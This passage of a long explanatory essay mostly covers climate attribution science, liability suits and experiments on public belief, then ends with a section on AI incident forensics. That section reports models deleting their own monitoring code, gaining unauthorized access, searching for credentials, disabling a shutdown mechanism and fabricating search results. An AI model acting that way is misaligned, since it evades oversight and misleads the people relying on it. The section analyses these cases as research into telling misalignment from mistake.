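Emmanuel Raju, Emily Boyd and Friederike Otto made this argument in *Stop blaming the climate for disasters* (2022). They wrote that disasters occur when hazards meet vulnerability, that people create much of the vulnerability, and that blaming the climate helps those responsible avoid accountability. Otto leads WWA, so the warning comes partly from inside the field. Myanna Lahsen and Jesse Ribot, in *Politics of attributing extreme events and disasters to climate change* (2022), were more critical of attribution itself.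 They argued that focusing on climate can obscure the social and political causes of a disaster and so keep them off the agenda of the governments that could address them.

The arithmetic of the invented city explains how this happens. Kai Chen, an environmental health researcher at Yale, says in Grist's *Europe’s hottest summer ever was also its deadliest* (2026) that air conditioning is less common in Europe than in the United States, where his research suggests that it can cut heat deaths by more than half. Suppose that it would cut them by exactly half in the invented city:

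| | Without air conditioning | With air conditioning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With warming | 25 | 12.5 |
| Without warming | 10 | 5 |

Warming accounts for 60% of the 25 deaths, and the lack of air conditioning for 50%. The shares add up to 110% because 7.5 of the deaths needed both causes, so removing either would have prevented them. Likewise, when researchers attribute 65% of Europe's heat deaths to warming, other causes can still account for more than the remaining 35%. Better cooling might have prevented more than half of those deaths, including many that warming also caused.

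A reader of the headline is unlikely to know this, and a mayor who failed to open cool public rooms has no reason to explain it. Researchers could reduce the problem by publishing the number of deaths local measures would have prevented next to the number due to warming. They would only have to run the same calculation with a flatter curve.

World Weather Attribution (WWA) does examine exposure and vulnerability, and these are sometimes its main finding, as in São Paulo. In August 2026 it published a study of floods in Assam, in north-eastern India, whose title attributes the damage to high exposure and structural vulnerability and calls the rainfall trends uncertain. This answers part of the objection, but Lahsen and Ribot are concerned about which findings become politically important, and a ratio is much easier to repeat than an explanation of drainage problems.

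### A collapsing mountain in Nepal

On 26 August 2026 about two square kilometres of rock wall and glacier ice broke away from Langtang Lirung, a mountain in Nepal near the Chinese border, and fell about 1,400 metres. Some of the ice melted on the way down and mixed with rock and river water. The flood reached a border post 22 kilometres downstream within seven minutes. By 12 September the authorities had confirmed 1,386 deaths, and 5,130 people were missing.

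World Weather Attribution's *Rapid Warming in the Himalaya Exacerbates Geohazard Cascades Beyond Adaptation Limits*, published three weeks after the collapse, explains that the team did not do a conventional study because such studies typically start from one well-defined weather event. Other steps of the usual method would have failed too. Hindustan Times' *2015 earthquake, glacier retreat, warming world* (2026) reports the team's estimate that a collapse of this size happens once every 1,000 to 10,000 years, so there is no series of yearly values to fit a curve to. Global climate models also don't simulate cracks in a rock face. The researchers instead listed the things that could have weakened the slope and asked how warming had changed each one.

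| Factor | Effect of warming |
| --- | --- |
| Frozen ground, which binds cracked rock together | Its lower limit has risen by about 100 metres per decade |
| The glacier below and on the rock | It has retreated by about half a kilometre since the 1990s |
| Rain and snow | More falls as rain, which can raise the water pressure in cracks |
| The heat of July and August 2026, the hottest months on record there | The region's climate is about 2°C warmer over the year than before industrialization |
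| The magnitude 7.8 earthquake of 2015 | None, though it may have weakened the rock |
| The structure of the rock | None, and it decided where and how the slope failed |

The figures for frozen ground and the glacier come from ETV Bharat's *Climate Change Made Deadly Nepal Glacier and Rock Collapse More Likely* (2026), and those for the heat come from ČT24's *Změna klimatu hrála významnou roli při zemětřesení v Nepálu* (2026). The Czech title translates as "Climate change played a significant role in the earthquake in Nepal", but the event was not an earthquake. Seismometers recorded an earthquake-like signal that morning because part of the mountain hit the valley floor.

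WWA calls climate change "a destabilising factor" on a slope whose geology already made it likely to fail, not the fundamental cause. It says warming "may have reduced" the slope's stability. Otto, a co-author, sounded more certain when she told Reuters that there was "absolutely no doubt" that climate change had played a role in preconditioning the disaster. The two statements are easier to reconcile if Otto meant the long-term changes, since scientists have measured the thawing ground and shrinking glaciers. How much those changes affected this particular slope is much less certain. Skeptical Science's *What we can and cannot say about climate change*, which appeared before WWA's study, makes the same distinction. Researchers who studied a dangerous glacial lake above Huaraz, in Peru, found it virtually certain that the glacier's retreat was outside natural variability, but the chain of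 causes behind a rock and ice avalanche is much more complicated.

In the terms used for floods and heatwaves, WWA gave reasons to think that p1 is greater than p0 but did not estimate either, so the fraction of attributable risk could be 0.05 or 0.95. WWA did not try to determine whether the collapse would have happened without climate change, and the study can't support a claim that it would not have. Nor can the study be used to attribute a specific share of the deaths or of the $2.7 billion in economic damage to climate change. On its own, it would be weak evidence in a lawsuit that required proof on the balance of probabilities.

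It can support decisions about other mountains, because engineers can look for slopes with the same combination of fractured rock, thawing ground and a retreating glacier, even if they can't estimate the probability that any of them will collapse. According to Down To Earth's *Climate change likely intensified Nepal’s cascading flood disaster* (2026), the researchers also concluded that no existing warning system could have given people in the worst-affected areas enough time. If that is right, the most useful question for Nepal is where to rebuild, which can be answered without a ratio.

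### From warming to one company's emissions

Billions of people have contributed to warming, but a plaintiff has to sue a specific defendant. Two attempts to trace the estimated effects of warming to named fossil fuel producers appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin return to Allen's 2003 question about liability and argue that the science is no longer an obstacle. They remove one company's emissions, including those from customers who burned its fuel, from a climate simulation and estimate how much cooler the world would have been. They then estimate how much less extreme heat each region would have had, and use the past relationship between extreme heat and economic growth to estimate the economic loss. They estimate that emissions linked to Chevron caused losses of between $791 billion and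 $3.6 trillion from 1991 to 2020.

The upper figure is more than four times the lower one, and the last step is the least reliable. Researchers can draw a mortality curve by comparing deaths on thousands of hot and mild days in a single city, but an economy has only one growth rate a year, and many things besides the weather affect it.

Yann Quilcaille and colleagues, in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, studied 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 and 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement. They attribute about half of the increase in the heatwaves' intensity since the late nineteenth century to these producers. They also calculate that each producer's emissions alone were enough to make possible at least 16 heatwaves that would have been virtually impossible in the pre-industrial climate, and that the largest producer's emissions were enough for 53.

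The second result is less damning than it sounds. If a heatwave lies just past the end of the fitted curve, a tiny amount of warming makes it possible under that curve, and the emissions of many companies could each cause that much warming. Whether a small cement producer "enabled" a heatwave therefore depends heavily on where the curve ends. The estimate of half the increase in intensity is more robust.

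Because harm doesn't rise in a straight line with temperature, the share attributed to a company also depends on the order in which the calculation adds each source of warming. In the invented city, half a degree of warming kills more people when it comes on top of two other degrees than when it comes first. Physics provides no basis for deciding which order is fair, or whether to blame the company that sold the petrol or the driver who burned it.

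### The death of Julie Leon

Julie Leon, 65, died of hyperthermia in Seattle on 28 June 2021, when the city reached 42.2°C. Her body temperature had risen to 43.3°C, according to the lawsuit her daughter Misti filed in May 2025. The Center for Climate Integrity, an advocacy group, says it was the first suit against oil companies over a person's death in a climate disaster (WYSU, 2025).

Leon's case avoids the difficulty of the 125 deaths in the invented city, because the suit names heat as the direct cause of death. The remaining question about the weather is whether she would have survived a cooler heatwave. WWA's finding that such extreme heat in the Pacific Northwest would have been virtually impossible without warming favours the plaintiff. But WWA also found that an equally rare heatwave without warming would have been only about 2°C cooler, and a defendant can argue that 40°C would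 also have killed her. The same ambiguity arose in the court's wording. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Leon v. Exxon Mobil Corp*, the court clarified in August 2026 that by whether the heatwave "would have occurred", it meant "occurred as it did".

There is a larger gap between the science and the legal claim. Misti Leon claims that the companies knew about the danger for decades, failed to warn the public and misled it, and so delayed action on climate change. She isn't suing over emissions as such, so the relevant comparison is with a world in which the companies had been honest. Callahan and Mankin's method removes all of a company's emissions, but honest companies would still have sold a lot of oil. To estimate how much less they would have sold, an expert would have to judge how voters, governments and customers would have responded to a warning in, for instance, 1985,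 which no climate model can do.

On 8 July 2026 the Washington state court refused to dismiss the case. The judge wrote that federal law on air pollution did not block it, because it sought damages for one person's death in a single weather event and did not try to regulate future emissions. The judge was "skeptical" that Leon could prove causation, but ruled that she had alleged enough to continue. The New Republic's *The First Wrongful Death Suit Against Big Oil* calls the decision "a big deal", though it notes that surviving a motion to dismiss doesn't mean a case will succeed.

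The court dismissed ConocoPhillips and a pipeline company in July, and in September Leon agreed to drop her claims against BP, Chevron, Phillips 66 and Shell, which leaves two Exxon Mobil companies and the fuel distributor Transmontaigne as defendants. The Climate Litigation Database lists no reason for her decision. The defendants gave notice that they would ask the state Court of Appeals to review the July ruling before a trial. By late November the database listed no decision on that request, but the same court had just refused early review in a similar suit by two Native American tribes (Adlin, 2026, *Oil Titans Lose Quick Appeal Bid In Wash. Tribal Climate Case*).

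Nearly 40 suits against oil companies over climate change are pending in the United States, according to Mother Jones' *Big Oil Is Getting Sued for Heat Deaths* (2026). At least five have reached discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear a case from Boulder, Colorado, about whether state law can be used for such claims, and many of the suits may depend on its ruling. Utah, Iowa, Tennessee, Oklahoma and Louisiana have passed laws that shield fossil fuel companies from suits over greenhouse gas emissions.

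Judges in several other states have dismissed similar suits. Michigan accused oil companies of conspiring to hold back electric cars and renewable energy, but the judge found the alleged conspiracy too remote from the higher energy bills, according to BIC Magazine's *Michigan lawsuit dismissed against major oil companies*. That was an antitrust case, so it didn't depend on the weather. But the same kind of objection could defeat a climate suit in which every number was correct, because courts require a cause to be reasonably close to the harm as well as necessary for it.

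### Speed, motive and peer review

With this much money at stake, each side accuses the other of letting motives shape the science. When the National Academies panel first met, Pielke called the project "institutionalized stealth advocacy in support of climate litigation", according to Eos. He has some evidence for a connection to litigation, since the field grew out of a question about suing. Patrick Parenteau, an emeritus law professor, also expected the panel's report to be "a huge boost" for the plaintiffs. WWA's researchers draw political conclusions too, and ended their study of the Nepal disaster by writing that it made phasing out fossil fuels more urgent.

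A researcher's motive doesn't make a probability ratio wrong, and the critics have motives too. Mother Jones reports that the American Petroleum Institute, the oil and gas industry's main lobbying group, made stopping "extreme climate liability policy" a priority for 2026, and that the industry has begun to challenge attribution science. Motive matters more where the method leaves room for judgement, as it did when WWA chose its headline for the Pakistan floods. A researcher who wants people to take climate change seriously may find it easier to accept a clear headline than a vague one. The best protection is to have someone with different sympathies check the choice.

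That is also the best argument for peer review, which rapid studies usually lack when they appear. WWA responds that its methods have been peer-reviewed, and it lists reviewed papers on both the methods and particular events. The main numbers for the Pacific Northwest heatwave were the same after review, but the review took until December 2022, about 17 months after the rapid analysis, when most of the public had moved on. Otto, a co-author of the 2025 study of heat deaths in Europe, also defended publishing it before review. In Modern Ghana's *Climate change linked to 16,500 heat deaths in European cities this summer*, she says that official death figures were not yet available and that the estimates were "in the right ballpark".

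This defence is reasonable for the method but incomplete for each study. A reviewer who approved WWA's procedure in 2020 has not checked the area, data or models the team chose for a flood last week. One unchanged result is also weak evidence that review rarely changes results, especially since estimates for Hurricane Florence, from a different team and method, fell by a factor of about ten.

The 2026 heat study is an encouraging exception. Nature Health accepted it before the researchers released it in September, so reporters had a peer-reviewed estimate within weeks of the end of the summer. This was easier because the team had already used the same calculation for earlier years and was applying it to new temperatures.

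The National Academies panel wanted more peer review, according to Inside Climate News. It also wanted attribution scientists to agree on shared standards so that different groups can compare and check each other's results. Standards might help more than peer review in the first week after a disaster, because they would settle some of the choices before anyone knows what results those choices will produce.

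Eos, citing Politico, reports that opponents requested scientists' emails under public records laws and tried to discredit the field, and that this pressure led two people to leave the panel. Alice Hill, a former federal prosecutor who worked on climate policy under President Obama, thinks the aim was to keep attribution science out of court. Such requests are legal, and the public has a legitimate interest in how a panel reaches its conclusions. But if the requests drive experts away, the panel's work gets less of the scrutiny its critics are asking for.

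Pielke's charge also fits the finished report poorly, because oil companies sued over storms and fires can cite the panel's low confidence about individual hurricanes and wildfires in their defence.

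## What attribution findings do to public belief

Most people who hear about an attribution study hear one sentence about it in a news report on a disaster. Many scientists hope that such sentences will change how people act. According to *The Behavioral Economics of Extreme Event Attribution* (Diekert, Goeschl and König-Kersting, 2024), this hope has become an important reason for doing the studies, but as of 2024 researchers had not documented a case in which publishing one led people to do more to limit climate change.

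For that to happen, people have to believe the finding, and the belief has to affect what they support or do. Researchers have fairly good evidence about belief, but their evidence about support and behaviour is thinner and harder to interpret.

### One added sentence

*Communicating the Impact of Climate Change on Extreme Weather* (Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 10,813 adults in India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant read one of six short texts. One was a control text about cheetahs. Another described the harm that heatwaves and floods do, without mentioning climate change. The other four added one sentence to that description, saying that, according to scientists, climate change had made either heatwaves or floods at least "200%" or "3 times" more likely in 2023. The researchers treat the two figures as the same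 increase.

Before and after reading, participants rated how much more likely climate change had made extreme weather in 2023. At the start, 65% already chose "a lot" or "extremely", the top two answers. The added sentence raised that share by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points compared with the cheetah text.

The researchers also report effects as d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary. The largest effect on this belief was 0.14. If the answers followed a bell curve, a random reader of the most effective text would give a higher answer than a random reader of the cheetah text about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

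Part of this small effect came from reading about bad weather. The paragraph that left out climate change had an effect of 0.06, so the added sentence accounts for about 0.08 of the 0.14, or perhaps three or four of the six percentage points. The 0.08 is the relevant figure for a journalist who will report a flood anyway and is deciding whether to mention an attribution study.

The further an outcome was from the sentence itself, the less the sentence affected it:

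| Outcome | Largest effect, compared with the cheetah text | Which of the four texts had an effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that climate change made extreme weather more likely | 0.14 | all four |
| Worry about climate change | 0.06 | three |
| Support for government action on climate change | 0.03 | the two about heatwaves |
| Clicking a link to WWA's website | none detected | none |

The effect on policy support came mostly from the British participants, and no text significantly affected it in the United States or India. Only 3.2% of participants clicked the link. The researchers excluded 2,604 people, nearly one in five of those who finished the survey, for failing an attention check. Newspaper readers skim too, so the same sentence probably has less effect in a newspaper.

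It made no significant difference whether the sentence was about heatwaves or floods. People who read that climate change had made floods more likely also became more convinced about heatwaves, and vice versa. They seem to have taken the sentence as general news about climate change. This is a problem for scientists who want the public to know that the evidence is much stronger for heat than for floods. The sentence about floods was also broader than an attribution study can support, because each study covers one event and some find no effect.

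### A real heatwave

An earlier experiment by the same group used a real event. In July 2023 more than 85% of Americans experienced temperatures above 90°F (32°C). Climate Central, an American climate communication organization, used its Climate Shift Index to estimate that climate change had made the heat at least five times as likely. About two months later, Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *Communicating the links between climate change and heat waves*, tested six ways of telling people this on 3,902 American adults.

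The wording "400% more likely" raised belief about the July heatwave the most. The share of people who chose one of the top two answers was 6 points higher than with the cheetah text and one point higher than with "5 times more likely". That one-point difference was statistically significant, but the larger experiment found no advantage for percentages in any of the three countries. Communicators can probably use whichever form they find clearer.

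Explanations also made little difference. Besides the figure, some participants read how rising temperatures and a mass of trapped hot air had produced the heatwave, how scientists compare simulations with and without human emissions, or both. The text with both explanations raised belief that climate change is making American heatwaves more likely by 9 points. That was only half a point more than the figure alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers measured belief, not understanding, so the explanations may still have taught people something.

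A text that described the heatwave without mentioning climate change also strengthened belief that climate change was partly responsible. The researchers suggest that it reminded people of news stories they had already seen. If so, subtracting its effect measures what one more attribution sentence adds, but understates the total effect of years of attribution stories. Another possible explanation is that some participants guessed what the accompanying map was about. It was Climate Central's map of places where climate change had made the heat more likely, and the researchers had removed its legend.

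The bare figure had no detectable effect on whether people wanted the government to do more about heatwaves. The only wording that clearly did better described such heat as occurring once every five years before climate change and at least once a year now. Its effect was 0.07, but it did less than the "times" and percentage versions to strengthen belief in the link. This could be useful, since a heatwave every summer is easier to picture than a ratio, but the researchers tested six texts on many outcomes, and a few differences of this size will appear by chance. The larger experiment did not include this wording.

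### Changing a choice

People risk no money when they answer a survey, so Diekert and colleagues studied whether learning the cause of a bad outcome changes what people do when money is at stake. They left climate change out so that participants' opinions about it could not affect the result.

Their 3,031 participants played a game in pairs. Each player chose a cautious action or a risky one. The cautious action paid $1. The risky action paid $3 if the other player was cautious, and nothing if both players took the risk. The computer also drew a ball from an urn, and if it was red, both players got nothing whatever they had chosen. The researchers told everyone that 40 of the 100 balls were red and that about 40 in 100 players took the risk. On average, then, the risky action paid

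0.6 × 0.6 × $3 = $1.08

and the cautious action paid 0.6 × $1 = $0.60, though the cautious player got something much more often.

Everyone played twice, with a new partner and a new draw in the second round, so the odds stayed the same. A player who cared only about the money therefore had no reason to change tactics after learning why the first round had gone badly. The researchers looked at the 614 players who took the risk in the first round and received nothing.

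| What players learned about the first round | Share who switched to the cautious action |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the cause | 32% |
| A red ball was the only cause | 24% |
| Both players' risk-taking was the only cause | 45% |
| Both causes were present | 34% |

The difference between 45% and 24% is strong evidence that the cause mattered to people. If the cause made no difference, a gap that large would appear in about one experiment in 250. The fall from 32% to 24% after a red ball is much less certain. If it is real, a study that finds climate change had nothing to do with a disaster might make some people a little less careful, which is a drawback of reporting such results honestly.

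Many players wanted to know the cause even when the answer was useless to them. After the second round, when they had no more choices to make, 69% said they were interested in learning it. They bid an average of nine cents for the information.

Diekert and colleagues conclude from the last row of the table that people change their behaviour only if the human cause is fairly unambiguous. That would be discouraging, because disasters nearly always have natural causes too. But when the ball was red and both players had taken the risk, either cause alone was enough to wipe out the payoff, so being cautious would not have helped. In a typical severe heatwave, by contrast, warming and an unusual weather pattern are both needed to reach the observed temperature. A player could correctly think "it would have happened anyway", but for many heatwaves that is wrong. The game had no outcome like the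 usual attribution finding, so it can't show how people respond to one.

The game also differs from climate change in a way that probably exaggerates the effect. Each player controlled half of the human cause and could remove that half by choosing differently, whereas one person who stops driving makes almost no difference to the next heatwave.

### What people already believe

Surveys measure what people believe before they read a new attribution statement of the kind tested in experiments. In *Comparing public and scientific extreme event attribution to climate change*, Zanocco, Mote and colleagues (2024) asked 1,071 Americans in September 2021 how confident they were that the increased frequency and severity of five kinds of weather could be linked to human-caused climate change. They compared the answers with the National Academies' 2016 review of attribution science.

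| Type of event | Public "very" or "extremely" confident | Scientists' confidence, as the researchers classified it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wildfires | 47% | low |
| Extreme heat | 42% | high |
| Extreme rain and flooding | 37% | medium |
| Hurricanes | 36% | medium |
| Tornadoes | 33% | low |

The public ranked these events in roughly the same order as the scientists, except for wildfires, perhaps partly because the survey took place during a historic wildfire season. The public's view of wildfires may also have been more accurate than it appears here. Zanocco and colleagues cite research that found a warming climate had doubled the area burned in the western United States between 1984 and 2015. The 2016 rating was low because individual fires are hard to simulate, but the survey asked about fires in general.

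Zanocco and colleagues also scored each person's agreement with the scientists, and the average was 38%. This average is hard to interpret because two of the five possible answers for each type of event counted as agreement. Someone who answered at random would score 40% on average, and someone who chose "slightly confident" every time would score 80%. Democrats scored lower than other people, but this is weak evidence that they understand the science less well, because lukewarm answers can score high.

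Party differences in confidence are clearer. Republicans were less confident than independents about all five types of event, and Democrats were more confident. Republicans who said that extreme weather had harmed them were more confident than other Republicans, except about heat. The harm may have changed their minds, or people who already believed in the link to climate change may have been more likely to say a storm had harmed them. Zanocco and colleagues looked for signs of the second explanation and found none, but their data on where people lived were too coarse to rule it out.

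*Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries. Participants rated how much climate change had increased the impact of six types of extreme weather in their country over the past decades. The average rating was 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, and it was above the midpoint in every country where the researchers asked. Participants also rated their support for five climate policies. People who thought climate change had increased the impact more also supported the policies more, for every type of weather.

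Exposure to extreme weather was a much worse predictor of support for climate policy. Cologna and colleagues estimated the share of each country's population affected by droughts, heatwaves, floods and other events in recent decades. For five of the seven types of event, people in more exposed countries were no more supportive. Countries with more wildfires were more supportive and countries with more heavy rain were less so, but both differences disappeared after controlling for land area and national belief in climate change. These are averages for whole countries, so they don't show whether people whose own homes flooded changed their minds. Ogunbode and colleagues (2019), whom Cologna and colleagues cite, found that floods in Britain made people see climate change as a threat only if they attributed the floods to it.

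### Why belief and support go together

The survey results seem to conflict with the experiments. People in the survey who link the weather to climate change also support climate policy, but strengthening that link in the experiments left support almost unchanged.

Effect sizes explain some of the conflict, because a message that barely changes belief can't change support much, even if belief matters. Suppose that the link in the survey is entirely causal, and that strengthening belief by one standard deviation raises support by 0.2 standard deviations (an invented figure). The added sentence strengthened belief by up to 0.14, so it would raise support by at most 0.2 × 0.14, or about 0.03, which is what Thomas-Walters and colleagues found for the two heatwave texts. The 2024 experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size, because its margin of error for policy support was about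 0.05 either way.

But the experiments are equally consistent with belief having no effect on support. The text that gave a percentage for floods strengthened belief as much as any other text but had no detectable effect on support.

Cologna and colleagues point out that the causation could also be reversed, because people who already support climate policies may be more likely to blame climate change for the weather. A third factor, such as general worry about climate change, may also produce both. The survey did not measure each person's general belief in climate change, so the researchers could not adjust for it.

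I think general attitudes explain most of the link, because people give such similar answers about different kinds of weather. Their answers would differ more if they judged each kind on its own evidence. In Cologna and colleagues' survey, the six ratings had a reliability of 0.92, where 1 would mean they all measured the same thing. In the American survey, Democrats were more confident than independents even about tornadoes, for which the scientific evidence is weakest. In the three-country experiment, a sentence about floods changed beliefs about heatwaves.

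Another explanation is that people form these beliefs over years, so reading one sentence changes them little. Among participants who heard about extreme weather in the media at least weekly, 78% chose the top two answers before reading anything, compared with 48% of the rest. That 30-point gap is about five times the effect of the most effective text. It overstates the influence of the media, because people who care about the climate probably also notice more stories about it. But the heatwave texts had about half as much effect on people who followed such news closely as on those who rarely saw it, as one would expect if earlier coverage had already persuaded the first group. Cologna and colleagues call for studies that follow the same people over time, which could show whether belief in the link or support for policy changes first.

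Some people's answers were also already near the top of the scale, so they could not rise much. In India, 82% of participants chose one of the top two answers at the start, and only one of the four texts significantly affected belief. Across all three countries, the text that described heatwaves as 3 times more likely had an effect of 0.20 on people whose belief was weak to begin with and 0.06 on those whose belief was strong. This ceiling effect explains the Indian results on belief quite well, but it doesn't explain the American results on policy, because only 55% of Americans started near the top and no text significantly raised their support for government action.

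How much an attribution finding could raise support also depends on the policy. In Cologna and colleagues' survey, 82% of people very much supported protecting forests and 75% very much supported more renewable energy, but only 29% very much supported higher taxes on fossil fuels. An attribution finding could hardly raise support for protecting forests. It could in principle raise support for fuel taxes, but people who dislike paying more for petrol may already accept that climate change makes heatwaves worse. Support was also particularly high in African countries, where people were among the least likely to link the weather to climate change, so people evidently have other reasons for wanting these policies.

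### How people explain a disaster

All these surveys named climate change in the question. People who have to think of a cause themselves may answer differently. *Attributions for extreme weather events* (McClure, Noy and colleagues, 2022), a review of psychological research on how people explain events, describes a study by Kumagai and colleagues (2004) of wildfires in California's Sierra Nevada. Participants blamed lightning, arson, discarded cigarettes or the way officials managed the forest, and nobody mentioned climate change. Fewer Americans knew about it then, but the form of the question probably matters too. McClure and colleagues report that people are more likely to name a single cause when they answer in their own words than when they rate a list of causes.

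People also tend to blame causes that come shortly before the event. After an earthquake, most blame the shaking for a collapsed building and overlook its poor design. Warming happens over decades, so it is easy to overlook in the same way.

McClure and colleagues argue that people judge causes by a different standard from the one attribution scientists use. In one set of experiments, participants read about a chain of events, such as a youth setting fire to a shrub and wind spreading the flames to a forest. They rated how good an explanation each event was, and how likely the forest fire was with and without it. The explanation ratings depended more on whether the event was enough to cause the fire than on whether the fire would have happened without it, which is what attribution scientists mostly measure. By the participants' standard, climate change is hardly a cause of the 2003 European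 heatwave, because Hannart and colleagues put the probability that it was enough to cause the heatwave below 1%.

Constant conditions are also easy to ignore. A fire needs oxygen, but nobody explains a house fire by the oxygen in the room. Climate change now affects all weather, so people may treat it as background and explain a disaster by whatever was unusual that day.

Changes in small probabilities are also hard to convey. If warming turns a 1-in-100-year flood into a 1-in-75-year flood, the yearly chance rises from 1% to about 1.3%. Scientists would see an increase of a third, but McClure and colleagues suggest that most people may see almost no change.

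Most of this evidence comes from research on other kinds of events, as McClure and colleagues acknowledge, and the experiments on attribution messages don't test it. Thomas-Walters and colleagues told people that climate change had made extreme weather more likely, then asked them how much more likely. A participant could give the top answer and still think a particular heatwave was just bad luck. A better test would ask people to explain the heatwave in their own words before and after reading the finding.

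McClure and colleagues advise scientists to tell people that an event might not have happened without climate change, and to compare this with the link between smoking and lung cancer, where most people already accept that several causes work together. They also recommend storylines, because people find it easier to follow how one disaster unfolded than to interpret a change in odds. This advice is sensible for heat. But if a flood's probability ratio could be below 1, telling people that it might not have happened without climate change would be true but misleading, since the flood might also have been worse without climate change.

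### Conflicting numbers

Participants in the experiments read one number from unnamed scientists, but people who follow the news may see several. McClure and colleagues describe focus groups in which Osaka and Bellamy (2020) showed members of the public and people who work on policy several analyses of the 2011–2017 California drought that used different methods and reached different results. Many participants thought climate change was only a secondary cause. The disagreement between the analyses led many of the lay participants to fall back on that view and to doubt whether science could explain a single event. Even participants who already knew about attribution thought it was too uncertain.

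Focus groups are too small to show how common this reaction is, and scientists disagree more about droughts than about heat. Still, the reaction is plausible given ratios as far apart as the 8 and 150 for the Pacific Northwest heatwave. Thomas-Walters and colleagues recommend clear and concise news coverage, partly because they think uncertainty makes a message less effective. But a journalist who reports only one number to avoid confusing readers leaves them unprepared for the next one. A sentence explaining that the two studies addressed different questions would be better.

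Ettinger (2023), in *Seizing the teachable moment*, a doctoral thesis that Otto helped supervise, reports more encouraging results from British focus groups about the heatwaves of summer 2019, finding that attribution results can be good at getting people's attention. According to Thomas-Walters and colleagues' summary of the published version, participants found "likelihood" easier to understand than "probability" or "magnitude", and larger numbers shocked them more. They were more confident in a result when they knew how scientists had reached it. The American experiment found that such explanations added almost nothing to belief, so people may value an explanation without being more persuaded by it.

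Ettinger also recommends that communicators separate the effect of climate change from the effects of exposure and vulnerability. This would partly answer the worry that attribution distracts people from bad planning and poor housing.

The experiments give little support to the idea, which the thesis title refers to, that people are most willing to learn about climate change just after a disaster. The flood text with a percentage had an effect of 0.10 on people who had recently experienced extreme weather and 0.18 on people who had not, and two of the American texts worked less well on people whom the July heatwave had harmed. People with recent experience were probably more convinced already, since 81% of them chose one of the top two answers at the start, compared with 46% of the others. Ettinger's interviews with Australians who lived through the 2019–2020 bushfires suggest that the trauma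 led some people towards climate activism but made it harder for others.

### Backfire and fading

A message backfires if it pushes people away from the belief it was supposed to encourage. Neither experiment with attribution messages found this. In the American one, even the "Dismissive", who think global warming is a hoax, is not happening or is not a threat, moved slightly towards the message or not at all. The researchers note that Dixon and colleagues (2019) had found a backfire among sceptics. The American experiment had only about 490 people for each text, and the Dismissive were a fraction of those, so it could have missed a small backfire in that group. It is better evidence against a large backfire among the public as a whole, and the three-country experiment supports the same conclusion.

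The effect of the American texts did not differ consistently by party either. Republicans and Democrats start far apart, but one sentence seems to move them by similar amounts, so repeating it to everyone would leave the gap between them about as wide as before.

Neither experiment shows how long the effect lasts, because participants answered immediately after reading. Some may have repeated what they had just read, and the effect could be much smaller a few days later. It could also build up if people hear similar findings after every heatwave. A three- or four-point effect would be negligible if it faded within a week but important if it accumulated over ten summers.

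Cologna and colleagues cite research that found extreme weather raises concern about climate change more when it is recent. If concern about the disaster fades, people will probably pay less attention to a finding that arrives a year later. This indirect evidence favors publishing quickly, although neither of these experiments compared an early finding with a late one.

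## How investigators tell misalignment from mistake in one AI incident

Investigators of an AI incident may have a log of everything the model wrote and did and still not know why it acted that way.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay about this problem, begins with a company whose model deletes the code that monitors the model's own actions. Perhaps the model was confused and only trying to make the software respond faster. In that case, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. But if the model was trying to escape oversight, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protection. The essay calls finding out which explanation is right "model forensics".

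### Two meanings of misalignment

The forensics researchers take their definitions from Shah and colleagues. A harmful action is misalignment if the AI system knew the action violated the user's intent and took it anyway. It is a mistake if the system didn't realize it was causing harm. The amount of harm doesn't matter. A model that wipes a customer's database because it misread a file name has made a mistake, while a model that skips a tedious check it knows the user wants is misaligned.

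Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "misalignment" more broadly, to include behavior that doesn't require the model to know that anyone would object. It assessed four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and found two forms of misalignment. One was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. The other was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing.

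The two usages can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Claude Mythos Preview sometimes completed tasks by aggressive methods that the user would not have endorsed. The forensics researchers list this among behaviours with a benign explanation, because the model seems to have been overzealous in pursuing the user's goals. But Anthropic lists reckless actions by Mythos Preview, such as searching for user credentials, as earlier examples of misalignment.

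The narrow definition suits the case of the deleted code, where the company needs to know whether the model will resist the fix. It is an imperfect guide even there, since a reckless model might get around a filter just because it is in the way. The broad definition is more useful to someone deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised on important files. Anyone who reports an incident should state which definition they mean, because many people will take "misaligned" to mean deliberate betrayal.

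It is also unclear what it means for a language model to know something. Jack Lindsey, whose comments the essay draws on, points out that a model may hold a belief at one point in a text and not at another, or one part of its network may drive an action while another part represents disapproval of it. The forensics researchers hope to avoid this difficulty by treating a motive as a simple factor that helps explain what a model does in many situations. On this view, a single transcript can't establish a motive, much as a single flood can't establish its own return period, so investigators need many runs under varied conditions.

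### Alarming behaviour with ordinary explanations

The essay lists ten cases in which a model did something that looked sinister and a closer look turned up a less sinister cause.

In one of them, models working through maths problems disabled the mechanism that would have shut them down, even when instructed not to. Although this looks like self-preservation, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated that the shutdown instruction took priority, the resistance disappeared. This is good evidence against a strong drive to survive, because a model with one would have had the same reason to resist after the clarification. But a weak drive that gives way to a clear order would produce the same result. The result also doesn't mean that models will always allow a shutdown in practice, because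 whoever writes the instructions may not think to add the clarification.

Another case looked like deception. Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers planted fake defamatory content about the company in the real ones. Anthropic's investigation suggested that the model took the planted text for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. Its training had taught it to ignore such attacks.

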